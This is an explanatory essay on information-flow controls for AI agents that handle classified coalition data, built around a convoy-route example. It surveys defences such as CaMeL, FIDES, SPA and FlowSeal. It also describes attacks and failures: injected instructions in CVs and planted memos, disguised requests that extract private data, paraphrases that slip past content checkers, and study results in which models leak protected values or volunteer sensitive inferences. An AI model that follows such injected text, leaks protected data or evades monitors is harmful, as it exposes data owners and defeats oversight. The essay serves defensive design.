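Label creep, the drift of a session towards the strictest label of anything it touches, is older than language models. In 1969 Clark Weissman described a time-sharing system that raised a file's label to match the most sensitive file open at the time. If someone writing a secret report looked up a spelling in an unclassified dictionary, the dictionary became secret, and it became top secret when somebody used it for the daily intelligence briefing.

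Agents are especially prone to this because they read widely and keep everything in one context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated, without a language model, how labels spread when several agents share a task. Each task was a set of dependent tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label, and every agent kept the strictest label it had met. They measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

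With five agents and 20 calls, four of them sensitive, the share was about 5 percentage points higher in a star, where all messages pass through a central agent, than with direct links between the agents that needed them. The central agent picks up every label and passes it on. A coalition orchestrator is in the same position.

Spreading the work over more agents reduced label creep, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. For the coalition, that would mean one sub-agent for ORCHID searches and others for everything else. No arrangement eliminated label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that organisations also need a way to lower labels. In the coalition, lowering a label would require a release decision.

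### Two models and CaMeL

Designers can also keep sensitive material out of the main model's context. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material they return. The privileged model refers to results by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

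*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns this pattern into a complete system called CaMeL. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports that CaMeL's privileged model translates the user's request into program code. Each value in the program has a record of its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policy that checks those records. The quarantined model's output cannot rewrite the program.

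Protection against leaks depends on those policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that CaMeL without policies keeps the two models but does not check where data goes. With correct policies, CaMeL can guarantee that a forbidden call does not run.

Suppose Adams asks such a system to find out which road is safer and send Berg the answer. The privileged model writes a program in which the quarantined model reads all three reports and returns "southern road". That value inherits D3's label, so the checker blocks sending it to Berg. The privileged model has not read D3, so it can still send Berg the road closures from the road survey (D1). The separation limits how far D3's label spreads, but it cannot make a conclusion drawn from D3 releasable.

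*Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes the rule that the model reading the sensitive material may have no tools. A sub-agent can read the material and keep using tools, subject to its own label, which rises as it reads. It returns a sealed result, and the main agent's label rises only if the main agent opens that result. An ORCHID sub-agent could therefore run follow-up searches on the bridge by itself.

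### FIDES and hidden variables

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a result only when showing it would make the context label stricter:

1. The tool returns a result, with labels on its fields.
2. The software shows the model every field whose label is no stricter than the context label. It stores each remaining field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
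3. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing the contents. The checker then uses the variable's own label for that argument.
4. The model can also put a question about the variable to a quarantined model, or open the variable itself. Opening it raises the context label for the rest of the session.
5. Before each call, the checker compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the tool's policy.

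If Adams starts a session at SECRET, releasable to A and B, the model receives D1 and D2 in full but only a name for D3. It can write Berg's brief from D1 and D2 and have the quarantined model summarise D3 for Adams alone.

FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a fixed list. A policy may then treat the answer more leniently than free text, since so short an answer can hardly carry an injected instruction. This reasoning is sound for attacks but much weaker for secrets, because even a one-word answer can be secret. If the question is whether the northern bridge will be safe on the second night, sending the answer "no" to Berg would need a release decision.

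Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Besides confidentiality, their labels record whether data is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The table leaves out attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful but the researchers did not:

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
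| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Hidden variables the model cannot open, with checks | 0 | 48% | 44% | 56% | 35% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Label checks alone stopped every attack, so the benefit of hiding results was that the agent completed more tasks. Except on travel tasks, FIDES completed more than the ordinary agent with checks. Many of the travel tools were safe to use on untrusted data, and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following the instructions inside.

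These figures are limited evidence about compartments. In the tests, the software hid data only because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. The researchers also left out the restricted answers, which few AgentDojo tasks needed. A staff that works with ORCHID every day could lose more or fewer tasks than the table shows.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any fixed sequence of steps, secret data cannot change what the agent writes to places with a lower label. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from the choice of steps, such as whether the agent contacted Berg at all. To cover that too, FIDES would essentially have to forbid the agent to write to any place with a lower label after it had read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

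### Planning with the labels in view

The model in FIDES does not know the policies, so it may open a variable it could have left closed and lose a tool it needs later. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added this knowledge in Prudentia, the system presented in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. The agent sees its current context label and each tool's policy. Before it opens a variable, it must explain why and list the calls it intends to make next.

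Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. Suppose a trustworthy e-mail contains ten jobs, each needing a protected tool. If the user vouches for the e-mail once, the agent can do all ten without a separate approval for each.

On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human approval and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It still uses FIDES's checks, so a planning mistake causes an unnecessary approval or a failed task but does not weaken the guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues also argue that studies seem to overstate how much such systems reduce task completion. The studies report reductions of up to 30% for FIDES and CaMeL, but they compare agents that get no human help with unprotected agents whose every action is assumed to have approval.

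In Prudentia, the agent cannot ask for a lower confidentiality label, because whether to release private information depends too much on the situation. It requests approval for the particular call instead. The coalition has the same reason to be careful, and Adams may also lack the authority to approve the release.

An agent with access to the labels could also send Berg a brief based on D1 and D2 before opening D3. This would leak nothing from D3, but the brief might recommend the northern bridge. The agent would then have evidence from D3 that the advice was dangerous, but be unable to correct it. For a convoy, it is better to read D3 first and ask nation A for a release decision.

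### Checking the whole plan before reading

SPA, which Girrens and Wang designed, goes further than CaMeL by checking the complete plan before any tool runs. The planner writes the plan once, in a small language with six kinds of step:

- retrieve a stored result
- call a tool
- put a question to a quarantined model
- show something to the user
- choose between two branches
- repeat steps for each item in a list

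The checker combines the labels as it goes through the plan. A step inside a branch also inherits the label of the data that decides the branch. If the plan contains "if the northern bridge is unsafe, message Berg", the message has an ORCHID label whatever its text. Unlike FIDES, SPA therefore also tracks information revealed by the choice of steps. If any tool call breaks the policy, SPA runs nothing and does not let the planner try again.

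Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several successive requests:

| Test | Label checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Successive requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Successive requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

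Planning before reading provided nearly all the protection. In the single-request test, the label checks stopped the last four of 949 attacks but reduced completed tasks by almost half, mostly by rejecting plans that passed untrusted results to protected tools. That seems a poor trade-off against AgentDojo's attackers, who work by planting text. The label checks matter more in the coalition, because a plan that follows Adams's request exactly can still send ORCHID material to Berg, and only the label checks would stop it.

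Checking in advance can block harmless plans, which matters more for classified searches. The checker has to label a search result before the search runs, so SPA gives each tool's output a fixed minimum label. `search_reports` can return D3, so its output would have to count as ORCHID and releasable only to A. SPA would then reject every plan that searches for reports and writes to Berg, even if the search would have found only the road survey. A separate search tool for each index would avoid this, because a plan that used only the non-ORCHID tools would pass.

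### Fresh sessions

The simplest remedy for label creep is to start again with an empty context. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a reset between tasks as secure, with the drawback that the agent loses everything it has worked out. Adams could have avoided the clash between the medical roster and the threat report by starting a new session, and would have lost almost nothing because the two tasks were unrelated.

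The brief is harder because it depends on what the agent has just learned. Adams could read the agent's ORCHID answer, open a new session limited to D1 and D2, and ask for a brief that recommends the southern road. Adams would then be deciding what a brief may reveal about the warning, as officers did before they had agents.

The request that starts the new session can carry restricted information into it. FIDES normally treats the user's message as public, so if Adams typed the bridge warning into the request, the agent could pass it to Berg without an ORCHID label. SPA gives the request its own label, which is safer, but someone still has to set that label correctly. The software should also prevent the old session from writing the new session's instructions.

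### Estimating what the model used

The designs so far assume that a model's output depends on everything the model has read. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked how often this is wrong in ordinary programs that call language models. In programs from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output. The paper's tool is meant to identify such inputs from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier piece of text.

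Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate that the model actually used an input. With its threshold set to miss at most 1% of real influences, it correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of the unused inputs, depending on the model. In an agent with label checks, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

The 1% is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. Someone who writes a document to evade the tool breaks that condition. Even without an attacker, a system that cleared ORCHID on this basis would leave about one in a hundred real influences unlabelled.

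Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence in bits. Their method nudges the numbers that represent a passage and observes how far the model's probabilities for the next word move. In their example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the agent recommends the applicant. The hidden instruction contributed 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's real criteria. The score for a passage is

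GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ is the size of the nudges and each λᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to nudges in one direction.

A computer-checked proof shows that the score does not understate the information that flows for very small changes around one fixed text. Label tracking requires knowing whether the output would differ if D3 had contained something else entirely, which the proof does not establish.

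The difference matters most when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues show that signals like GIF's weaken as the probability of the chosen word approaches 1, even if the answer depended on the passage. Qwen3-8B, a model they tested, left less than 1% of the probability for any alternative in about one in five outputs. If D3 makes the agent certain of the southern road, GIF might show almost no influence from D3.

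In tests on six models, GIF was better at finding injected instructions than leaks of private data. Štorek and colleagues measured how often a run with a violation scored higher than a run without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GIF's average score across the models was 0.75 to 0.92 on two sets of injection tests and 0.64 to 0.75 on the privacy tests, depending on how many of the top-ranked words they examined. A small model can do the analysis for one up to 200 times its size with little loss, so the method could work with commercial models whose internals are closed.

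*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests including such estimates in the labels, so that each output's label would show how much each source influenced it. That could help a reviewer decide which sentences of a brief to examine first. The estimates should not be the sole basis for releasing a brief, because no law or coalition agreement permits the release of secret material on the grounds that its influence on the text was only 5%.

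An estimate is safer when the software uses it to choose the texts for a rewrite. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which texts influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those texts alone. If the estimate points to D1 and D2, the new brief comes only from them, even if the estimate was wrong about the first draft. The software would have to reuse Adams's original request, because instructions written after the agent had read D3 could carry the warning into the new brief.

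### Memory between sessions

Many agents save notes for later, which can undo the protection of a fresh session. Suppose an agent working for Adams saves the note "avoid the northern bridge on the second night" on Monday, then reads it on Tuesday while working for Berg. If the note has no label, neither saving it nor reading it looks wrong.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe a similar case involving Mem0, a memory system for agents. An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in one session and includes it in a report three days later. Their tool, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's logs after the event. It looks for copied and reworded passages, uses a model to judge whether the agent would have acted differently without a given source, and follows saved notes from one session to the next.

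On 400 test scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the cases in which tracked material had reached a sensitive action, and 92% of its alarms were correct. A baseline based on FIDES detected 54%, and only about half of its alarms were correct. Cai and colleagues built the test set around the kinds of flow their tool looks for, so the gap probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. NeuroTaint's results are also estimates, and they come too late to stop a message to Berg.

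Storing the label with the note is more reliable. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, combines the agent's context label with the labels of everything a command reads. It attaches the result to every file the command creates or changes, and the label remains after the session ends. Files without a stored label get a default label from the shell's configuration.

SPA stores each result's content with a label and a short description. The planner writes the description before any tool runs, so the content cannot leak into it. A later planner sees only the description and uses it to decide whether the result is relevant. With label checks on, later requests retrieved the earlier result they needed in 90% of the cases where one existed.

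The checker should treat a saved note as a record and apply all five conditions when an agent tries to read it. It would then deny Berg's agent access to Monday's note. Each note should also list its sources, so that administrators can find the notes that depend on D3 if nation A withdraws it or corrects its label.

### The model's host

Each time the model writes its next step, the software sends the context to the computer that runs the model. The operator of that computer therefore receives everything the agent has read, even if the agent never calls an outgoing tool. Palantir's *Data governance* describes this for the connection between its Foundry platform and AI tools. Data stays in Foundry when developers work inside the platform. When they work on their own machines, tool results go to Anthropic if they use Claude Code and to Microsoft if they use Copilot in the VS Code editor. Palantir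 disables the local option by default.

FIDES does not normally check this transfer, because Costa and colleagues assume that no attacker can observe what passes to and from the model. They say a system can also check requests to the model when this assumption doesn't hold. The assumption would not hold in a coalition if the model ran on nation B's computers or in a data centre not approved for ORCHID.

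The host therefore needs a label like any other recipient, and the software has to check it before a tool result enters the context. After `search_reports` returns D3, the software should work out the label the context would have with D3 in it and compare that with the host's label. If the host is not approved for ORCHID, the software must withhold D3 or move the session to a host that is.

Hidden variables offer a third option. The quarantined model could run on nation A's own ORCHID machine while the main model runs on the shared SECRET network. The main model's host would then receive a variable name instead of the report. The name should be something like "result 3", because a name like "northern bridge source warning" would reveal the secret.

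## Checking what leaves the system

A host approved for ORCHID protects the source report (D3) only until the agent writes something that goes elsewhere. People are most likely to inspect the answer on Adams's screen, but the agent also writes to other places.

### The ways out

| Way out | Who can read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer on screen | The user, and anyone the user shows it to | The recommendation to Adams |
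| Tool arguments | Whoever runs the tool | A request that `plan_route` avoid the northern bridge |
| Messages | The recipients, including other agents | The brief to Berg, or instructions to the terrain sub-agent |
| Saved files and notes | Everyone with access to the folder, now or later | A draft brief in the mission's shared folder |
| Logs | Administrators and auditors | The text of a brief that the checker refused to send |

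Logs are easy to overlook. If the checker refuses a brief but records its text, the log entry contains ORCHID material and needs the context label too. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) adds another channel, the echo, in which a tool repeats its arguments in the result it returns.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how many leaks an inspection of final answers misses. They ran 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business on five models, all now old. When a coordinating agent delegated work to others, private data that the task did not require appeared in the final answer in 27% of runs and in messages between agents in 69%. In 42% of runs, the data appeared only in internal messages or shared memory, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed about three in five of the leaking runs. In one real workflow they audited,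 a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between agents of the same organisation. In the coalition, some of this sharing would be harmless, since two agents with the same approvals may exchange D3. Sending D3 to the terrain sub-agent would be a breach, because that agent has no ORCHID approval.

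### Permission to read and permission to pass on

Adams may read D3, and `plan_route` is on the mission's list of tools. A checker that verified only those two facts would let the agent paste D3 into the tool's arguments. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, point out that ordinary tool permissions leave this gap, because they determine whether an agent may call a tool but not what it may put into each argument. Their authorisation test has five parts:

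allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*)

Here *s* is the source, *d* the piece of information, *p* the purpose, *r* the destination and *f* the field that will hold *d*. A violation occurs if *d* is in the model's context, the model writes *d* or something derived from it into *f*, and the policy does not allow that combination.

The access rule already covers most of what this check needs, but not which field of a tool call the information goes into. Suppose the threat report (D2) gives the convoy's departure time, which `plan_route` needs. The tool has a `departure` field, which it discards after the calculation, and a `notes` field, which it prints on a card for civilian drivers. The agent is allowed to put the time in `departure` but not in `notes`. A free-text field can hold anything the model has read, so designers should leave such fields out of tools that can work without them.

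### How often models copy protected values

Dong and colleagues tested whether models respect such limits when the rule is only in the prompt. They asked each model to draft the details of a product offer and gave it an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which it was authorised to include. At the lowest of six pressure levels, the form had empty fields for these values. At higher levels, a planted memo presented them as required, with growing urgency and claims of authority. The researchers combined the six levels with four versions of the privacy rule and ran each combination once on each of five models, for 120 sessions.

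Protected values appeared in the tool arguments in 60 sessions. The models usually copied most of the profile, with an average of 3.25 of the four values in each leaking session. The table gives the number of sessions with a leak:

| Rule in the prompt | All models | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
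| Share as little as possible | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Do not send these four values without authorisation | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| The same, tied to purpose and destination, and overriding any memo | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The strictest rule stopped the leaks from both DeepSeek models, but Sonnet 4.6 leaked as often as it did with no rule. A headquarters that tests its prompt on one model cannot assume it will work on another.

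There are too few sessions to rank the models, since one session changes a cell by 17 percentage points. Haiku also looks better than it should, because the software could not extract any arguments from 10 of its 24 responses and the researchers counted those as sessions without a leak. Five of the other 14 leaked. The data was civilian, every session used the same task, and the software captured each call before sending it, so nothing left the system. The results therefore cannot predict how often an agent would leak ORCHID material.

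Reading the model's explanations would not have caught these leaks reliably. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and none of the responses in those sessions contained the wording about exceptions that the researchers searched for.

In a separate test, Dong and colleagues checked whether a customer's income could influence a model's output without being copied into it. They changed only the income and checked whether the two DeepSeek models offered a different product tier. The tier never changed in 60 calls. When the rules allowed income to determine the tier, it did so in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an effect. The result is reassuring only for these two models and the income field.

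### Checking arguments in code

As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose a monitor between the model and its tools. Like the policy checker, it relies on facts that the model cannot edit. It takes the purpose from the active task, the destination and permitted fields from the tool's registration, and the source from the data's record. The monitor searches every argument for protected values and applies the strictest action that any of them requires. From strictest to mildest, the actions are to block the call, ask for confirmation, transform the value, remove it, or permit the call. As in *LEANGUARD*, a confirmation covers only one exact call, which the monitor identifies by a digital fingerprint.

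Administrators can also register conversions in advance. If they register that an income of $175,000 becomes "premium", the monitor recognises "premium" as income data. The coalition could similarly register "avoid northern bridge" as derived from D3.

In a small check of the code, the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three authorised ones. But it does not detect paraphrases that nobody registered, and a model can describe an unsafe bridge in many ways. The context label applies whatever the wording, so the label check should come first, followed by the search for protected values in case someone mislabelled a record.

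### The release check

When a recipient fails the check against the context label, the system can block the output, redact it, or refer it to a release authority. The release authority here is an officer whom nation A has authorised to release its information to partners.

| Output | Records the agent has read | Result of the comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Adams | D1, D2, D3 | Adams meets every condition | Send |
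| Call to `plan_route` | D1, D2, D3 | The tool's host has no ORCHID approval | Block |
| All three reports to Berg, as hidden variables | None | Berg may receive D1 and D2 but not D3 | Redact: send D1 and D2 only |
| Brief to Berg | D1, D2, D3 | Berg has no ORCHID approval, and nation B is not on the label | Refer to the release authority |

Redaction works in the third row because the agent has read none of the reports and each part still has its own label. The agent wrote every sentence of the brief after reading D3, so redaction does not work there.

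### Pairing a taint tracker with a content checker

If the label blocks every brief that follows a sensitive report, staff will want software to identify the harmless ones. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, present a system called FlowSeal that does this for personal assistants. It combines a taint tracker, which records the protected material an agent has read, with a language model that examines outgoing text:

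1. Each protected record has an owner and a list of authorised recipients. Software notes which records the agent reads.
2. Code intercepts every outgoing message or edit. It lets through anything for a trusted recipient and stops anything for a blacklisted one.
3. For any other recipient, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, but not the conversation. It answers only "safe" or "blocked".

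The attacks used to test FlowSeal disguise a request for private data as ordinary work. In one, an outsider shares a document and asks the agent to fill in its part. In another, the outsider sends a list of true and false entries for the agent to clean up, and the entries it keeps reveal which are true. In a third, the outsider makes the request in one channel and collects the answer in another. These attacks obtained 52%, 76% and 44% of the protected items, respectively, from an assistant whose prompt contained detailed rules on consent. With FlowSeal, they obtained 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. Across all the attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%.

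Shim and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed:

| Configuration | Items leaked in the shared-document attack | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple consent rules in the prompt | 31.8% | 75.9% |
| Detailed consent rules in the prompt | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Content checker replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Content checker replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
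| No interception of calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |

The content checker makes the system usable. Without it, strict tracking blocked every harmless task, partly because the test treated every recipient as unknown and the data owners ignored all requests for consent.

The harmless tasks needed no protected data, so Shim and colleagues tested permitted sharing separately. With FlowSeal, only 33% of the requested items reached the recipient when the owner was willing to consent, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. The agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal. In a headquarters, the same caution could prevent Berg from receiving a report that nation A was willing to share.

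Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the content checker makes a mistake. They report that its main mistake is missing paraphrases, and an agent would most likely give away D3 by paraphrasing it. Their tests excluded prompt injection, although the checker would receive any text planted in a proposed message.

For classified data, a "safe" verdict that overrides the context label would also be a release decision, which a model has no authority to make. The coalition could use the checker only to add restrictions, by running it on briefs that had already passed the label comparison. It might then catch a passage from D3 that someone had mislabelled. The checker would have to run on a machine approved for ORCHID, because it needs D3 to compare with the briefs.

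Checkers do worse when they have only the outgoing text. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested whether models could find sentences that American officials may withhold as internal deliberation, using 4,502 sentences from Clinton-era White House files. The best setup on a small local model found 80% of them, but only 54% of the sentences it flagged were deliberative. Deliberation is a vaguer category than a warning about a bridge, and a larger model might do better. Still, a checker that missed one sensitive sentence in five could only assist a human reviewer.

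Such checkers are also hard to evaluate. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), two reviewers examined 25 cases in which a model disagreed with the benchmark and found the benchmark wrong in 15.

### Filters between classified networks

Berg's mailbox may be on nation B's own network. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, requires a cross domain solution between a SECRET or TOP SECRET network and any network in another security domain (*Gateways*, 2026). A cross domain solution blocks all traffic except what a fixed policy permits.

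These systems work best on messages with a fixed format. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) recommends giving such messages a dedicated field for their classification, which the filter compares with what the receiving network may hold. According to American guidance reproduced by myctrl.tools, a filter can also check the length of each field and whether its value is on an approved list. Free text offers much less to check, and the directorate warns that confidence falls as data becomes more complex and that lists of forbidden words do not stop deliberate leaks.

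The coalition could define a route message with four fields: road, departure time, expiry and classification. The road field would accept only "north" or "south", so the agent could not put the source's name in it. Software would have to fill in the classification from the context label, because a model could get it wrong. But the filter could not detect whether "south" came from the road survey or from D3, so a message based on D3 would still need a release decision.

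The ISSE guard, a filter for transfers between American networks, applies a separate policy in each direction and can also require one or two human reviewers, according to CSIAC, a US defence information centre. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes cross domain security as a way of managing the risks in data flows rather than a single appliance. On that view, the agent's release check and the network filter are two stages of one process, and each can stop a brief that the other missed.

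### Human release review

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires a trustworthy source to review, authorise and digitally sign all data exported from SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. The source can be a person or a service, provided the chief information security officer has approved it. The rule therefore allows automatic release, which would suit fixed-format messages better than an agent's prose.

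A person can judge what a sentence reveals, but not if part of the file is hidden from them. In 2022 an official at the British Ministry of Defence shared a spreadsheet thought to cover a small number of Afghans applying to move to the UK. It also contained hidden data on more than 18,000 people, according to the ICO (2025), the UK's data protection regulator. The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when an excerpt was circulating online. BBC News' *MoD staff warned not to share hidden data before Afghan leak* reported that staff had been warned about hidden tabs before the leak.

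The Australian Signals Directorate likewise considers people unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, especially when the material is long or arrives often. Agents can produce a lot of such material. Civil Service World's *ICO issues guidance on disclosing documents securely following MoD security breach* describes the regulator's later guidance, which recommends converting files to simpler formats to reveal hidden rows, sheets and metadata. A release system could convert every brief to plain text before review and send only the converted version.

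### Releasing the brief to Berg

After reading all three reports, Adams's agent drafts this brief: "Use the southern road. It is longer but open to heavy vehicles. The northern bridge will be unsafe on the second night." The checker holds it and refers it to nation A's release authority. The obvious edit is to delete the last sentence, but the reviewer also has to decide whether the first one gives away the warning. For that, the reviewer needs to see:

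- the exact text and any attachments, in the form Berg will receive
- every record the agent read, with its label, including D3 in full, so the reviewer needs ORCHID approval
- Adams's request and the purpose of the brief
- Berg's clearance and nation, and the current members of the mailbox
- a comparison draft from a new session that could read only D1 and D2

The comparison draft shows what the agent would have recommended without D3. As with any fresh session, the request may not contain anything from D3.

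If the comparison draft also recommends the southern road, the reviewer can release it instead of the edited draft. The comparison draft is labelled SECRET, releasable to A and B, and Berg meets every condition. The reviewer's knowledge of D3 may still influence the choice to release this draft, but none of the draft's wording comes from an agent that had read the report.

If the comparison draft recommends the northern bridge, removing D3 makes the brief dangerous. The reviewer then has to decide how much of the warning nation A can share. "Use the southern road" would protect the convoy, but Berg knows the road survey and might guess that nation A has other information. "Avoid the northern bridge on the second night" is more useful but reveals more. If both sentences would put the source at risk, a person, not software, has to decide whether nation A changes the convoy's orders through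 its own commanders or accepts the danger to the convoy.

Once the reviewer approves a version, the system signs that exact text for that recipient, so the agent cannot change it or send it to anyone else. The log should record who authorised the transfer, what was sent, and where, when, why and how it was sent, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends. The approval does not change the first session's context label. If Berg replies with a question and Adams's agent drafts an answer in that session, the answer needs its own review.

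## Leaks that remain when every call was allowed

Berg may learn something about the source report (D3) even if the policy checker allowed every search behind Berg's brief, the release authority approved the text, every label is correct, and no document contains an injected instruction. This is because people draw conclusions from what they are allowed to see and from what is missing.

### Non-interference

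Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a standard that rules this out. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that users give the system, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence without the commands of group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with user *u* if

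view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* − *G*) for every *w*

In the worked example, *G* is everyone with ORCHID approval and *u* is Berg. An ORCHID officer entered report D3, so removing the group's commands also removes D3. Berg must therefore see exactly what Berg would have seen if nobody had written it.

Language models vary their answers at random, so the standard for agents has to compare probabilities. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic version for agent programs written in its own small language. The proof does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

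SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits non-interference with giving military multilevel security a formal basis. But a useful assistant rarely meets this standard. Berg would have to get the same brief whether or not D3 existed, so the warning could never help Berg's convoy.

Goguen and Meseguer's policies can make exceptions for named commands, so the coalition could require that ORCHID officers affect what Berg sees only through a signed release. That is a reasonable standard for the software, but it does not limit how much a release reveals. Goguen and Meseguer also say that their approach does not cover unauthorised conclusions drawn from authorised information, which they call the aggregation problem.

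### Permitted facts that add up

Suppose a fuel order, a list of drivers on leave and a road-closure notice are each CONFIDENTIAL. Together they show the night a convoy will leave, which is SECRET. The context label is still CONFIDENTIAL because each record is, so the checker would let the agent send a summary of all three to a contractor cleared only for CONFIDENTIAL.

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined, which intelligence analysts call the mosaic effect. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents cause this without an attacker. In their opening example, an assistant preparing an expense report for the user's manager finds a restaurant charge, a lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a web search about non-compete clauses. The report reveals that the user may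 be looking for a new job.

One benchmark has 1,000 synthetic civilian cases. Each task requires results from two to five tools, and a sensitive conclusion can be drawn only by combining them. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases, although the task never required it. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% with two results to 93.4% with five.

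These figures show that models state conclusions nobody asked for. For example, an agent that has to tell the contractor which trucks to load might also give the departure night. The figures do not show how often agents leak in ordinary work, because every case was designed to contain the pieces of a secret.

Instructions and training reduced the problem only partly. For four of the models, switching on step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate from 89.4% to 81.4%. Adding an instruction to include only what the task needs lowered it further, to 69.8%, but also cut task completion from 97.9% to 94.2%. In 11% of the runs without that instruction, the conclusion appeared in the reasoning text but not in the answer, so the reasoning text is also worth checking. Qiao and colleagues also trained one model to leave such conclusions out, which lowered its rate on a separate test set from 78.4% to 64.8%.

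An agent can also reveal a secret through a series of queries to an outside service. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) reports that research agents using six open models frequently disclosed company information through their web searches, and that training them only to do the task better made this worse. A planning agent that asked a public service about bridge weight limits, moonlight and fuel stations would reveal much about a convoy to the service's operator.

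*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls aggregation unsolved in the general case. It cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of 14 business scenarios. The paper suggests recording which sources contributed to each result, restricting which sources an agent may combine, and tracing how one result depends on another.

The coalition's most direct remedy is a list of sensitive combinations, each with its own label. When a session has read the fuel order, the leave list and the closure notice, the software raises the context label to SECRET. But somebody has to think of each combination in advance, and twenty kinds of record can form 1,140 groups of three. A long list would also block much harmless work.

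### Two counts that differ by one

Suppose a mission dashboard shows every member how many reports mention the northern bridge. It shows seven, but Berg's own search returns six, so Berg knows there is one report that nation B may not read. If the total was six yesterday and Berg's search results have not changed since, Berg also knows that the report arrived since yesterday.

Counting only the records that each user may read removes the difference. Berg would see six in both places, but Adams would see a different total for the same bridge, and Berg's total would understate the danger.

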